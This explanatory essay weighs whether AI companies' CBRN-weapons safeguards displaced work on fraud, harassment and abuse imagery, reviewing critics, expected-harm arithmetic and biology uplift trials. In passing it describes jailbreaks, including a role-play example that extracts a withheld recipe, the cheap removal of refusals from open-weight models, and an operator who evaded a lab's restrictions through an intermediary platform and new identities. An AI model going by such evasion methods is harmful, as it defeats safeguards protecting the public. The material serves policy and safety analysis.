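# Did Weapons-Focused AI Safeguards Displace Work on Fraud, Harassment and Abuse Imagery?

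## What the dispute is about and what would count as displacement

The companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, try to stop people from using them to do harm. Part of that work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that can explain laboratory technique to a student might also explain it to someone who wants to grow a pathogen, so developers train and monitor their models to withhold that kind of help. Another part concerns harm that people already do with AI: fraud, harassment, non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including images made or altered with AI.

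*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, classes CBRN weapons, fraud, CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery together as intentional misuse. But the evidence behind safeguards against weapons differs a good deal from the evidence behind safeguards against fraud and abuse. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. According to the same report, scams, blackmail and intimate imagery made with AI are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited.

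Critics, many of them from AI ethics, argue that work on weapons safeguards drew attention, money and skilled people away from harms that were already happening. Whether it did depends partly on facts about budgets, staff and software, and partly on what "drew away" means.

### The vocabulary of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that stops people from using an AI system to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes three types. System safeguards apply to people who already have access, access safeguards keep people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other defences working as attackers learn. To see how these fit together, suppose a restaurant chain runs a cooking chatbot and wants to keep its house sauce recipe secret.

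The chain would probably begin with refusal training, which trains the model itself to decline. Engineers collect requests for the sauce, pair each with a polite refusal, and adjust the model until it also declines new requests. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists this method alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer the training. The Forum treats the reliability of such methods as an open question.

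A classifier is a separate model that checks what a user types or what the chatbot is about to answer, and blocks or flags anything that would reveal information the chatbot is supposed to withhold. The dispute is partly about how far a classifier built for one kind of request can serve for another.

Another customer asks the chatbot for a short play in which a dying chef recites the recipe to his apprentice. If the chatbot obliges, the customer has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, as if the same play could extract every secret recipe the chain owns. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The chain could also close the accounts of customers who keep trying, which is an access safeguard.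 For biology, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind similarly vet users before granting access to advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful end with an AI system than with other tools. If a library book already contains the same information, the system adds very little. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group an AI system and another group only the internet. In one such comparison, the AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Marginal risk is a related idea that applies to a whole model. It is the risk the model adds beyond what existing technology already allows. Both ideas also apply to abuse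 imagery. Forgers could paste a face onto a naked body long before AI, so the uplift from an image generator is that it makes this faster and cheaper and requires less skill.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. If the chain released the chatbot itself instead of letting customers talk to it on the chain's servers, any customer could retrain it to hand over the sauce and run it without the classifier. The AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals, and that a developer cannot fix a weakness in copies it no longer hosts.

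### 2023

The dispute took its present shape within a few months. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 31 March DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, replied that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations deploying it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center added in the release that the world must also address the harms already being felt.

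DAIR called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices, which reach well beyond deliberate misuse, and the extinction statement concerned advanced AI in general. Neither side was arguing about weapons classifiers or CSAM. CBRN weapons became central with the first safety frameworks, the documents in which developers name the dangers they track and what they will do when a model poses them.

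Anthropic (2023) published the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September. It covered only catastrophic risks, meaning damage on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Testing for bioweapons risk was the "first area of effort". The company measured how much risk a model added compared with search engines and textbooks. It left rival companies' language models out of that baseline so that one company's release of a dangerous model could not be used to justify another. It also described the policy as complementary to its work on misinformation, bias and toxicity, and it already had a classifier to detect harmful prompts and answers in general.

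OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. None of them names fraud or abuse imagery. Dawn (2023) reported that the framework allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

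A critic can read the missing categories as a ranking of whose injuries count, while a developer can read them as a division of labour in which a trust-and-safety team handles scams under a different policy. The frameworks alone are not enough to show which reading is right, because they list the extreme risks a company promised to watch for and contain little about who was doing what day to day.

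### Attention, money and engineering effort

Three different things might have moved, and people who say "displaced" do not always specify which they have in mind.

One kind of displacement concerns public attention, meaning what newspapers cover, what voters worry about and what legislators spend their time on. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws against AI-aided bioweapons, which Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* described as a rare act of agreement among rivals. Critics point to events like this. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* makes the opposite complaint, that lawmakers around the world concentrate overwhelmingly on AI-generated media, bias and misinformation and overlook new threats. Both complaints could be right if executives and legislators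 attend to different things.

Attention can also be measured in more than one way. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter Normal Tech, separates concern, which people express when a pollster asks about AI, from salience, which is whether they rank AI above other issues. Concern is high, but salience is tiny. In Gallup polls, about half a percent of people name AI or advancing computer technology as the most important problem. A dramatic warning could therefore fill the news for a week without changing people's concern about deepfakes.

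Displacement can also mean a shift in grants, salaries, posts and published papers. These are easier to count than attention, but an increase in one area need not mean a decrease in another. A foundation that cares only about pandemics may fund work on AI and pathogens with money that would never have gone to fraud prevention.

The remaining meaning of displacement concerns developers' own engineering effort, including who builds which classifier, which kinds of request testers try to get past the safeguards, and which product gets the strongest defences. There is direct evidence of unevenness here. The AI Security Institute found jailbreaks much easier to find outside biological misuse, and concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. That fits the critics' account but doesn't prove it, because the institute also gives a reason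 for the gap that is unrelated to priorities. A category with few innocent uses is easier to defend without obstructing legitimate users. A phishing email, by contrast, looks much like a real notice from a bank, so a filter that stops one will tend to stop the other.

Reclassifying a risk can look like reducing work on it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories when it revised its framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns that risk instead to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. A count of framework categories would show a loss, but the work on persuasion might have shrunk, stayed level or grown, and only staffing or enforcement figures could show which.

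### The test

A claim of displacement is true only if weapons work grew, work on present-day misuse fell or grew less than it otherwise would have, and the growth in weapons work caused that shortfall. Neglect is a weaker claim, which requires only that present-day misuse got less work than it warranted, whatever the reason.

Work on present harms was displaced if people did less of it than they would have done had weapons work not grown, with everything else the same. It was neglected if they did less than the harms warranted. A problem that nobody ever funded can be badly neglected without any displacement, because people would have done little work on it anyway. Displacement can also occur without neglect, as when a well-staffed abuse team loses two engineers to a weapons project but still has all the people it needs.

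The right response depends on why these harms were neglected. If developers moved engineers from fraud and image abuse to weapons work, moving some of them back would help victims. If the neglect has another cause, for example because preventing scams earns developers nothing or because no law requires it, cutting weapons work would free people and money that might never be used to help those victims.

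*N* depends on a value judgement as well as data on harm. *E* is a matter of fact, but nobody can observe it, so causation is the hardest part of the test. Timing alone is weak evidence because much else in AI changed after 2022. Better evidence would show the two kinds of work competing for the same limited resources. Examples would be managers reassigning a team, a funder closing one programme to pay for another, or a difference between developers that invested heavily in weapons safeguards and otherwise similar developers that did not.

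Much of the argument over displacement relies on percentages, which can easily mislead here. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on present harms and 10 on weapons in an early year, then 150 and 200 some years later. Present harms' share of these papers falls from 91% to 43%, even though the number of papers on them rises by half.

| | Early year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on present harms | 100 | 150 | up by half |
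| Papers on weapons | 10 | 200 | twentyfold |
| Present harms as a share of both | 91% | 43% | down 48 points |

The share of papers on present harms has more than halved, while their number has grown by half. A critic will cite the share and a defender the number, but neither figure is *E*. Weapons research displaced nothing if there would have been 150 papers on present harms without it, and it displaced 70 papers if there would have been 220. The case for the higher figure would be much stronger if many of the 200 weapons papers were written by people who used to study scams than if they were written by virologists who would never have studied scams. The share can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a funding cut left 90 papers on present harms and 5 on weapons, the share would rise to 95% even though there was less work on present harms.

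*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how 2,182 AI safety papers treat harm to Black communities, found that the share of papers mentioning harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold, which means the number of such papers also grew roughly thirtyfold. The study argues that a field which claims to protect everyone rarely writes about people. That is a serious argument for neglect, but a steady 11% is not evidence of displacement. Catastrophic risk also made up little of the literature, at 28 papers, or 1.3%. Safety abstracts mostly described what models do, such as attacks, outputs and jailbreaks, and 37% framed no harm at all. A paper on resisting jailbreaks might help against both a poisoner and a blackmailer, so anyone who counts papers by type of harm has to decide how to classify it, and the totals can depend on that decision.

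## The case that weapons work took attention and money from harms already happening

Before any AI developer had published a safety framework, critics were already complaining that harms already happening were losing attention. In 2023 they objected to talk of human extinction, and most did not mention weapons safeguards. A smaller group later criticized the focus on CBRN weapons in particular. The two complaints share a premise, but evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

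In August 2023, Bender and Hanna argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that hypothetical AI dangers were distracting from existing ones. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna directs research at DAIR, the institute that had answered the pause letter that spring. They listed wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as dangers of AI tools already on the market, and called these "the real threat". Scientific American printed the essay in its February 2024 issue under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

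Bender and Hanna say the distraction starts in corporate laboratories. In their account, companies publish research that outsiders cannot reproduce, people who fear an AI takeover cite it, and regulators turn towards imaginary scenarios. Their example is the summer of 2023, when executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments on AI risk that Bender and Hanna call toothless. They want policymakers to rely instead on peer-reviewed work, including social science, about people whom automated systems already hurt. Many of the harms they cite, such as housing discrimination and wage theft through management software, come from the ordinary use of AI, so safeguards against misuse would not prevent them, whether designed to stop poisoning or blackmail.

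### Finite money and attention

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in a 2023 essay, which The Wire Science reposted from the magazine Undark, that raising speculative risks above concrete harms has an opportunity cost. He granted that society can in theory attend to immediate and long-term dangers together, but wrote that "in practice, money and attention are finite". He also pointed out that the extinction statement itself used the word "priority", which means ranking one thing above another.

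Using a finite resource for one purpose means giving up another use of it, but who loses out depends on what that other use would have been. A legislative committee that spends three of its twelve hearing days on extinction has nine left for everything else, and may well spend a day less on deepfakes. A company with a growing budget can hire a virologist for its weapons team without dismissing anyone who investigates scams. Calo's premise is therefore more convincing for lawmakers' time and newspaper front pages than for staffing at AI developers.

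His own account supports this. He guessed that acting on extinction would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories, and he called the cost a pittance compared with the effort of repairing the harm AI already does. If he was right, work on extinction took very little money from work on present harms. Instead, it would have reduced public pressure, and he suspected this suited companies that would rather not pay for repairs.

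Calo also observed that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many members of their privacy, security and ethics teams. This is the closest the essay comes to evidence about staff. But he attributed it to shareholders' dislike of the expense, which would have existed even if nobody had feared extinction. The layoffs are therefore good evidence that companies neglected this work, but weak evidence that fear of extinction displaced it.

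### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Critics later paid more attention to how people set priorities. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, wrote that anyone who sincerely wants to anticipate harm should begin by working out which harms are most likely. The list of dangers people can imagine is endless, he argued, while biased automated decisions are an existing problem that remains unsolved. He reported that people in policy meetings he attended apologise before voicing doubts about superhuman AI. He also thought that decades of science fiction have made lawmakers and journalists easier to persuade with warnings of extinction. This is one participant's account, and it covers attention but not budgets.

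Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticized the arithmetic behind the priority. It defines longtermism as the view that the far-future effects of an action should dominate decisions made today. Longtermists often rank causes by expected value, multiplying how much is at stake by the chance of affecting it. Suppose a policymaker can spend the same sum on preventing 10,000 cases of image abuse for certain, or on lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, the second option saves a million lives in expectation. By this measure the second option is better, and it would still be better if the first prevented twice as many cases.

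Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such sums are expert opinions, because nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from repeated observations. They also reject the idea that a large enough number can outweigh a violation of someone's rights. They write that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but not while one side's method guarantees that its concerns come first.

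This objection is weaker against weapons safeguards. Anthropic's first policy set its threshold for catastrophe at thousands of deaths, which anyone can weigh against other causes without counting future generations. A person could reject longtermism outright and still want a chatbot to withhold instructions for growing a pathogen.

The position paper cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, directed to AI safety research, along with grants from OpenAI and a British-led international funding programme. All of this money went to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which is different work from blocking weapons requests. Müller and Spielkamp give no comparable total for present harms, and they do not show that the foundation would otherwise have spent its money on fraud or abuse imagery. They do claim directly that immediate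 risks such as emotional manipulation can suffer when research on existential risk takes a substantial part of alignment funding, a claim that could be checked against grant records.

The dispute returned to the news in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Prospect, a British magazine, quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said people from the industry are believed whether they promise wonders or predict doom, while journalists ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics. In the same article, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave existing technology ungoverned.

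But the article also lists help with building bioweapons among the real dangers, though the writer doubts that this would be easy in practice. This version of the argument separates harm that people do with AI from the threat of a machine that eliminates humanity, and it groups weapons with disinformation in the first category. Someone could agree with the whole article and still approve of spending money on a bioweapons classifier.

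### The charge against the CBRN focus

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the narrower accusation that discussion of the dangers of general-purpose AI models had concentrated overwhelmingly on CBRN weapons, and that this "occluded a much-needed conversation" about how armed forces were already using AI. Those uses were intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which includes deciding whom to watch and whom to attack. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Whittaker works at Signal, the messaging service.

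Unlike Calo's, their account includes a mechanism. People worried that a sufficiently powerful model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and they assumed that a model's power grows with the computation used to train it. The October 2023 US executive order on AI therefore required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Others proposed limits on releasing open-weight models.

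Almost no existing model reached the reporting threshold, so the rule in effect exempted the models that armed forces were adapting at the time. Neither measure addressed the personal data inside the models. Khlaaf and colleagues regard those data as what makes the models dangerous, because an armed force can use information about individuals to draw up target lists.

Their main cases are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model, but present them as a precedent for proposals to use such models in war, including a suggestion that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise targets. In autumn 2026 The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* also used Lavender as an example, to argue against talk of extinction. The danger it described came from machines that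 work exactly as their owners wish.

So the best-developed version of the CBRN charge is about war, not fraud or abuse imagery. The same mechanism could still affect those harms. Many image generators used to make sexual deepfakes run on a phone or a laptop. A reporting rule that covers only the models trained with the most computing power would probably miss them, however well it worked for weapons. If lawmakers choose rules with one danger in mind, they may leave others unregulated, even if nobody cuts a budget or moves staff.

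It is unclear whether the CBRN focus caused the silence about military uses. Khlaaf and colleagues support the word "overwhelmingly" with examples of policy, not a count of hearings, papers or rules. They mention that the US government restricted bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to certain countries in 2024, which shows that officials could work on personal data and computing thresholds in the same period, but they point out that the restrictions did not cover models trained on such data. They also leave open whether policymakers omitted military uses deliberately, to weaken regulation, or simply did not consider them. If the omission was deliberate, officials would probably have avoided the subject even without the CBRN focus.

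In 2024, a group of representatives made a similar charge against SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. They objected that it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" and largely ignored demonstrable harms, including non-consensual deepfakes. The Nation (2024) replied that California had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them aimed at those harms. The number does not settle much, since a legislature can introduce a bill and never pass it, but it does show that a prominent bill on extreme misuse had not stopped legislators from drafting others.

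### Observed victims and modelled scenarios

The critics have a stronger case when they compare the evidence for the two kinds of harm. People have already suffered from AI-made sexual images. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a Telegram bot, documented by researchers by 2020, that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Offenders have used such images for extortion, and the victims' distress is a harm in itself. By 2023, people had used freely available image models in this way in several incidents.

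The evidence on weapons, by contrast, comes from tests and estimates. The AI Security Institute's virus comparison tested written instructions, which are one step in a process that also includes obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. Researchers have to estimate how the later steps would go. The precautionary safeguards of 2025 also rested on tests of what models might make possible.

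That contrast supports the critics' claim that the harm exists, but it is weaker evidence of how large the harm is because, as Bengio and colleagues noted, systematic data are scarce. The Telegram figure covers the output of one tool and predates the current generation of image models.

Totals from hotlines and police forces also need careful reading, because they count reports. They rise when abuse increases, but also when a company scans more of its files or several companies report the same picture. Reported fraud losses include scams of every sort, and victims often cannot tell whether the scammer used a chatbot to write the message. A large total can therefore show that a crime is common while showing little about how much AI contributed.

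### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues designed a framework for measuring that contribution in open-weight models, but the reasoning applies more widely. Suppose forgers in one country make 1,000 fake sexual images a month with photo-editing software. A free image model appears, and the number rises to 5,000. Websites then improve their detection and remove 500 of the additional images before anyone sees them. The model's marginal contribution is 3,500 images a month. The original 1,000 don't count toward it, however much harm they do.

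The framework has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through them for intimate images that someone has altered digitally:

| Step | What the analyst asks | Answer for altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | How much happens without open models? | Forgers long used Photoshop, and later face-swapping tools |
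| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit, Stop NCII, coordinates removals, but the software has spread widely |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, after which people without skill can use it |
| Ease of defence | Can new defences absorb the addition? | Nobody can recall models that run on a phone, though authorities can pursue specially adapted models and the images themselves |
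| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could fail? | Misuse of released models will continue even if later models have strong safeguards |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk for intimate imagery, and that plausible defences seemed hard to put in place. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models and because defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the flaws.

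One study found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was available online. Two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle for an attacker, in which case controls on later stages would help more.

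Critics have a stronger argument than the observation that present harms are real. Anthropic's 2023 policy judged weapons by their marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied a similar test to several harms and found clear evidence of added risk for intimate imagery, but too little evidence to judge bioweapons. A company that took its own test seriously had reason, in early 2024, to treat image abuse as at least as urgent as weapons. That supports a charge of neglect against any developer whose image tools contributed to the abuse, but it does not show what caused the neglect.

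The framework does not give priority to every present harm, however. Kapoor and colleagues use AI-written phishing emails as an example of a danger that existing defences address well, because the filters on email services and operating systems catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. When AI adds only a little to a crime, even a common and costly one, a safeguard in the AI system would prevent only a little of it.

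They examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing and voice-cloning scams to biosecurity and CSAM, and found the analysis of risk incomplete in six. They said an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot by itself establish that open models added to the danger. They also warned that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has yet thought of. Developers who worry about new weapons would say the second limitation matters more.

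The biological evidence has also changed since 2024. The AI Security Institute's virus comparison used the internet alone as its baseline, as Kapoor and colleagues had asked, and the people with AI did better. This result weakens any argument that still relies on the two early studies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* nevertheless reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date, because users may later adapt an open-weight model and weaken its protections. The framework uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate that better reasoning makes misuse more practical when a model remains easy to jailbreak.

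### Which steps can be tested

The argument, assembled from different authors, consists of six claims. Five are factual, although one of these concerns a world that nobody can observe directly.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has added substantially to fraud, harassment and abuse imagery | Factual | Evidence that offenders would have done about as much with older tools |
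| The case for weapons safeguards depends mainly on experiments and models | Factual | Documented attacks in which AI gave real help |
| Both kinds of work draw on the same people, money or attention | Factual | Separate funders, specialists and audiences |
| Present-day misuse would have received more work if weapons work had not grown | Factual, but counterfactual | Similar developers or funders who did little on weapons and no more on abuse |
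| Safeguards and rules made for weapons do little for victims of other misuse | Factual | The same methods blocking both kinds of request |
| Harm to known victims should come before a larger but uncertain harm | Value judgement | No measurement could refute it |

The claim about a common pool needs the most scrutiny, because displacement doesn't follow from the other claims without it. Calo asserted it for society as a whole, Müller and Spielkamp for alignment funding, and Khlaaf and colleagues for policy debate. Different people control each of those pools, and only the records of each can show whether work on weapons took anything out of it. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the value judgement in the last row. Salvaggio would start with the most likely harms, while an official responsible for pandemic preparedness may think it reckless to wait for the first victims.

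## Three replies: shared methods, greater severity, and other causes of neglect

People who reject the charge of displacement usually argue that work on weapons also helps against fraud and abuse imagery, that weapons deserved to come first, or that companies neglected present-day misuse for reasons unrelated to weapons. Many make all three arguments together, though the arguments depend on different facts and in places contradict each other.

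### Shared methods and shared worry

To stop a chatbot from helping with pathogens, a developer has to collect examples of dangerous and innocent requests, train a classifier on them, hire people to try to bypass it, and set up a process for reviewing the accounts it flags. Only some of this work is specific to biology. If, hypothetically, the project takes ten engineers a year and six of them build things that would work for any kind of request, a scam classifier built afterwards would need only four. A company might assign four engineers to fight scams even if it would never have assigned ten.

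Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 gives some support to the shared-methods reply. According to *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026), the report covers activity that the company disrupted in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In May 2026 the company's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus spread more easily. Anthropic then found that the request came through an intermediary platform that let users get round its regional restrictions. Scammers can use such a platform as easily as biologists can, so a classifier meant to detect weapons work may also expose other kinds of misuse. However, the operator later regained access under new identities.

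A report that covers both weapons and other misuse does not prove that the work on them was shared. The AI Security Institute notes that developers may design a monitoring model for a single category of request. Only tests on both kinds of request can show how far a classifier's methods carry over from one to the other.

The other half of this reply is about attention. Someone who learns that a chatbot might help a stranger grow a virus is unlikely to conclude that deepfakes are harmless, and may well become more suspicious of the whole industry. Narayanan had made the distraction argument himself, but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He thought that neither individual people's opinions nor the groups that lobby on AI policy had been distracted. In his view, campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety have often benefited from each other since 2023, even though they have generally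 been unwilling to work together.

This reasoning works better for worry than for budgets, because the total amount of worry isn't fixed. It holds for a committee's hearing days only if alarm about weapons leads the committee to add more days than it spends on weapons.

### Putting weapons first

Some people accept that weapons came first and defend the choice because the possible harm is so large. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model with strong skills in one field, such as biology, could cause a disaster long before any system matched people at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction by AI, but in *AI as Normal Technology* they accept expected-utility reasoning about biological risk, including pandemics. They cite a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a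 pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year.

They disagree with many AI safety researchers about the remedy. They think AI makes existing dangers worse, but object to treating biological risk as a problem for AI safety methods such as alignment. They see the size of the danger as a reason to spend more on pandemic preparedness, and only indirectly on classifiers. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes their wider position and argues against labeling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority.

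### The expected-harm calculation

The expected-value method that Müller and Spielkamp criticized can also rank a weapons classifier against other work. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a developer can have one team spend a year on either a weapons classifier or a classifier for scams and sexual deepfakes. Without the weapons classifier, the developer's model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. The weapons classifier would stop half of those attacks, preventing 50 expected deaths a year. The other classifier would spare 20,000 people a year from fraud or deepfakes.

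To compare the two, the developer has to decide how many of those victims count for as much as one death. If the answer is 1,000, the weapons classifier is worth 50,000 victims spared, two and a half times as much as the alternative. Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumption changed | Added yearly chance of attack | Deaths in an attack | Share of attacks stopped | Expected deaths prevented | Equivalent in victims | Better choice (against 20,000) |
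|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 100,000 | 50% | 50 | 50,000 | Weapons |
| Attacks are less likely | 0.01% | 100,000 | 50% | 5 | 5,000 | Scams and deepfakes |
| Most attackers switch to another model | 0.1% | 100,000 | 10% | 10 | 10,000 | Scams and deepfakes |
| Attacks are less likely but far deadlier | 0.01% | 10 million | 50% | 500 | 500,000 | Weapons |

If the other figures stay the same, the two classifiers are equally valuable when the model adds 0.04 percentage points to the chance of an attack. The value placed on a death matters as much as this probability. Someone who accepts every other figure in the first row but counts a death as equal to 300 scam victims would choose the scam classifier, because 50 deaths would then equal only 15,000 victims.

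The calculation also covers only the first team. Suppose a second weapons team would raise the share of attacks stopped from 50% to 55%. That would prevent five more expected deaths, equivalent to sparing 5,000 scam victims on the same figures, but the same people could spare 20,000 victims by working on scams. Severity alone therefore can't justify putting everyone on weapons, though it can justify putting weapons first. Even someone who accepts the starting figures has a reason to move to present-day misuse once the main weapons defences exist.

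Forecasts exist for part of this calculation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. This includes laboratory accidents and outbreaks that didn't involve AI, so the share due to AI would be smaller.

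A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. In the invented calculation, someone at 0.005% should choose the scam classifier even if AI accounted for the entire risk, while someone at 1% should choose the weapons classifier if AI accounted for a twentieth of it. So people who agree on the method and the moral weights can still give opposite advice.

The survey's median forecast rose by 0.4 percentage points, to 0.7%, on the assumption that 25% of novices with chatbots would complete a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. That increase is ten times the break-even figure in the hypothetical calculation, but it depends heavily on whether chatbots help novices that much.

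### What trials and tests show about uplift

The survey was built around a real trial. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers involved. Nobody knew whether beginners could use that kind of help to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

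They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teacher. The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the companies' main barrier, so the trial measured how much the models themselves could help a novice.

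Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, which was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rate the internet group achieved, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some secondary results favoured the chatbots. On cell growing, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The chatbot group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later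 analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result surprised the forecasters, whose median prediction had been 27% with chatbots and 12% without. When Parry and colleagues surveyed them again, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A company that followed expert opinion in 2025 would have had good reason to take biological uplift seriously, even though the experts overestimated that year's models.

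Chatbots helped much more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The accuracy result agrees with the AI Security Institute's finding on novices who wrote instructions for recovering a virus, which also tested planning rather than laboratory work.

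The two research groups disagree about laboratory work itself. The AI Security Institute reports, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a chatbot, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But Hong and colleagues found that neither using chatbots more nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells.

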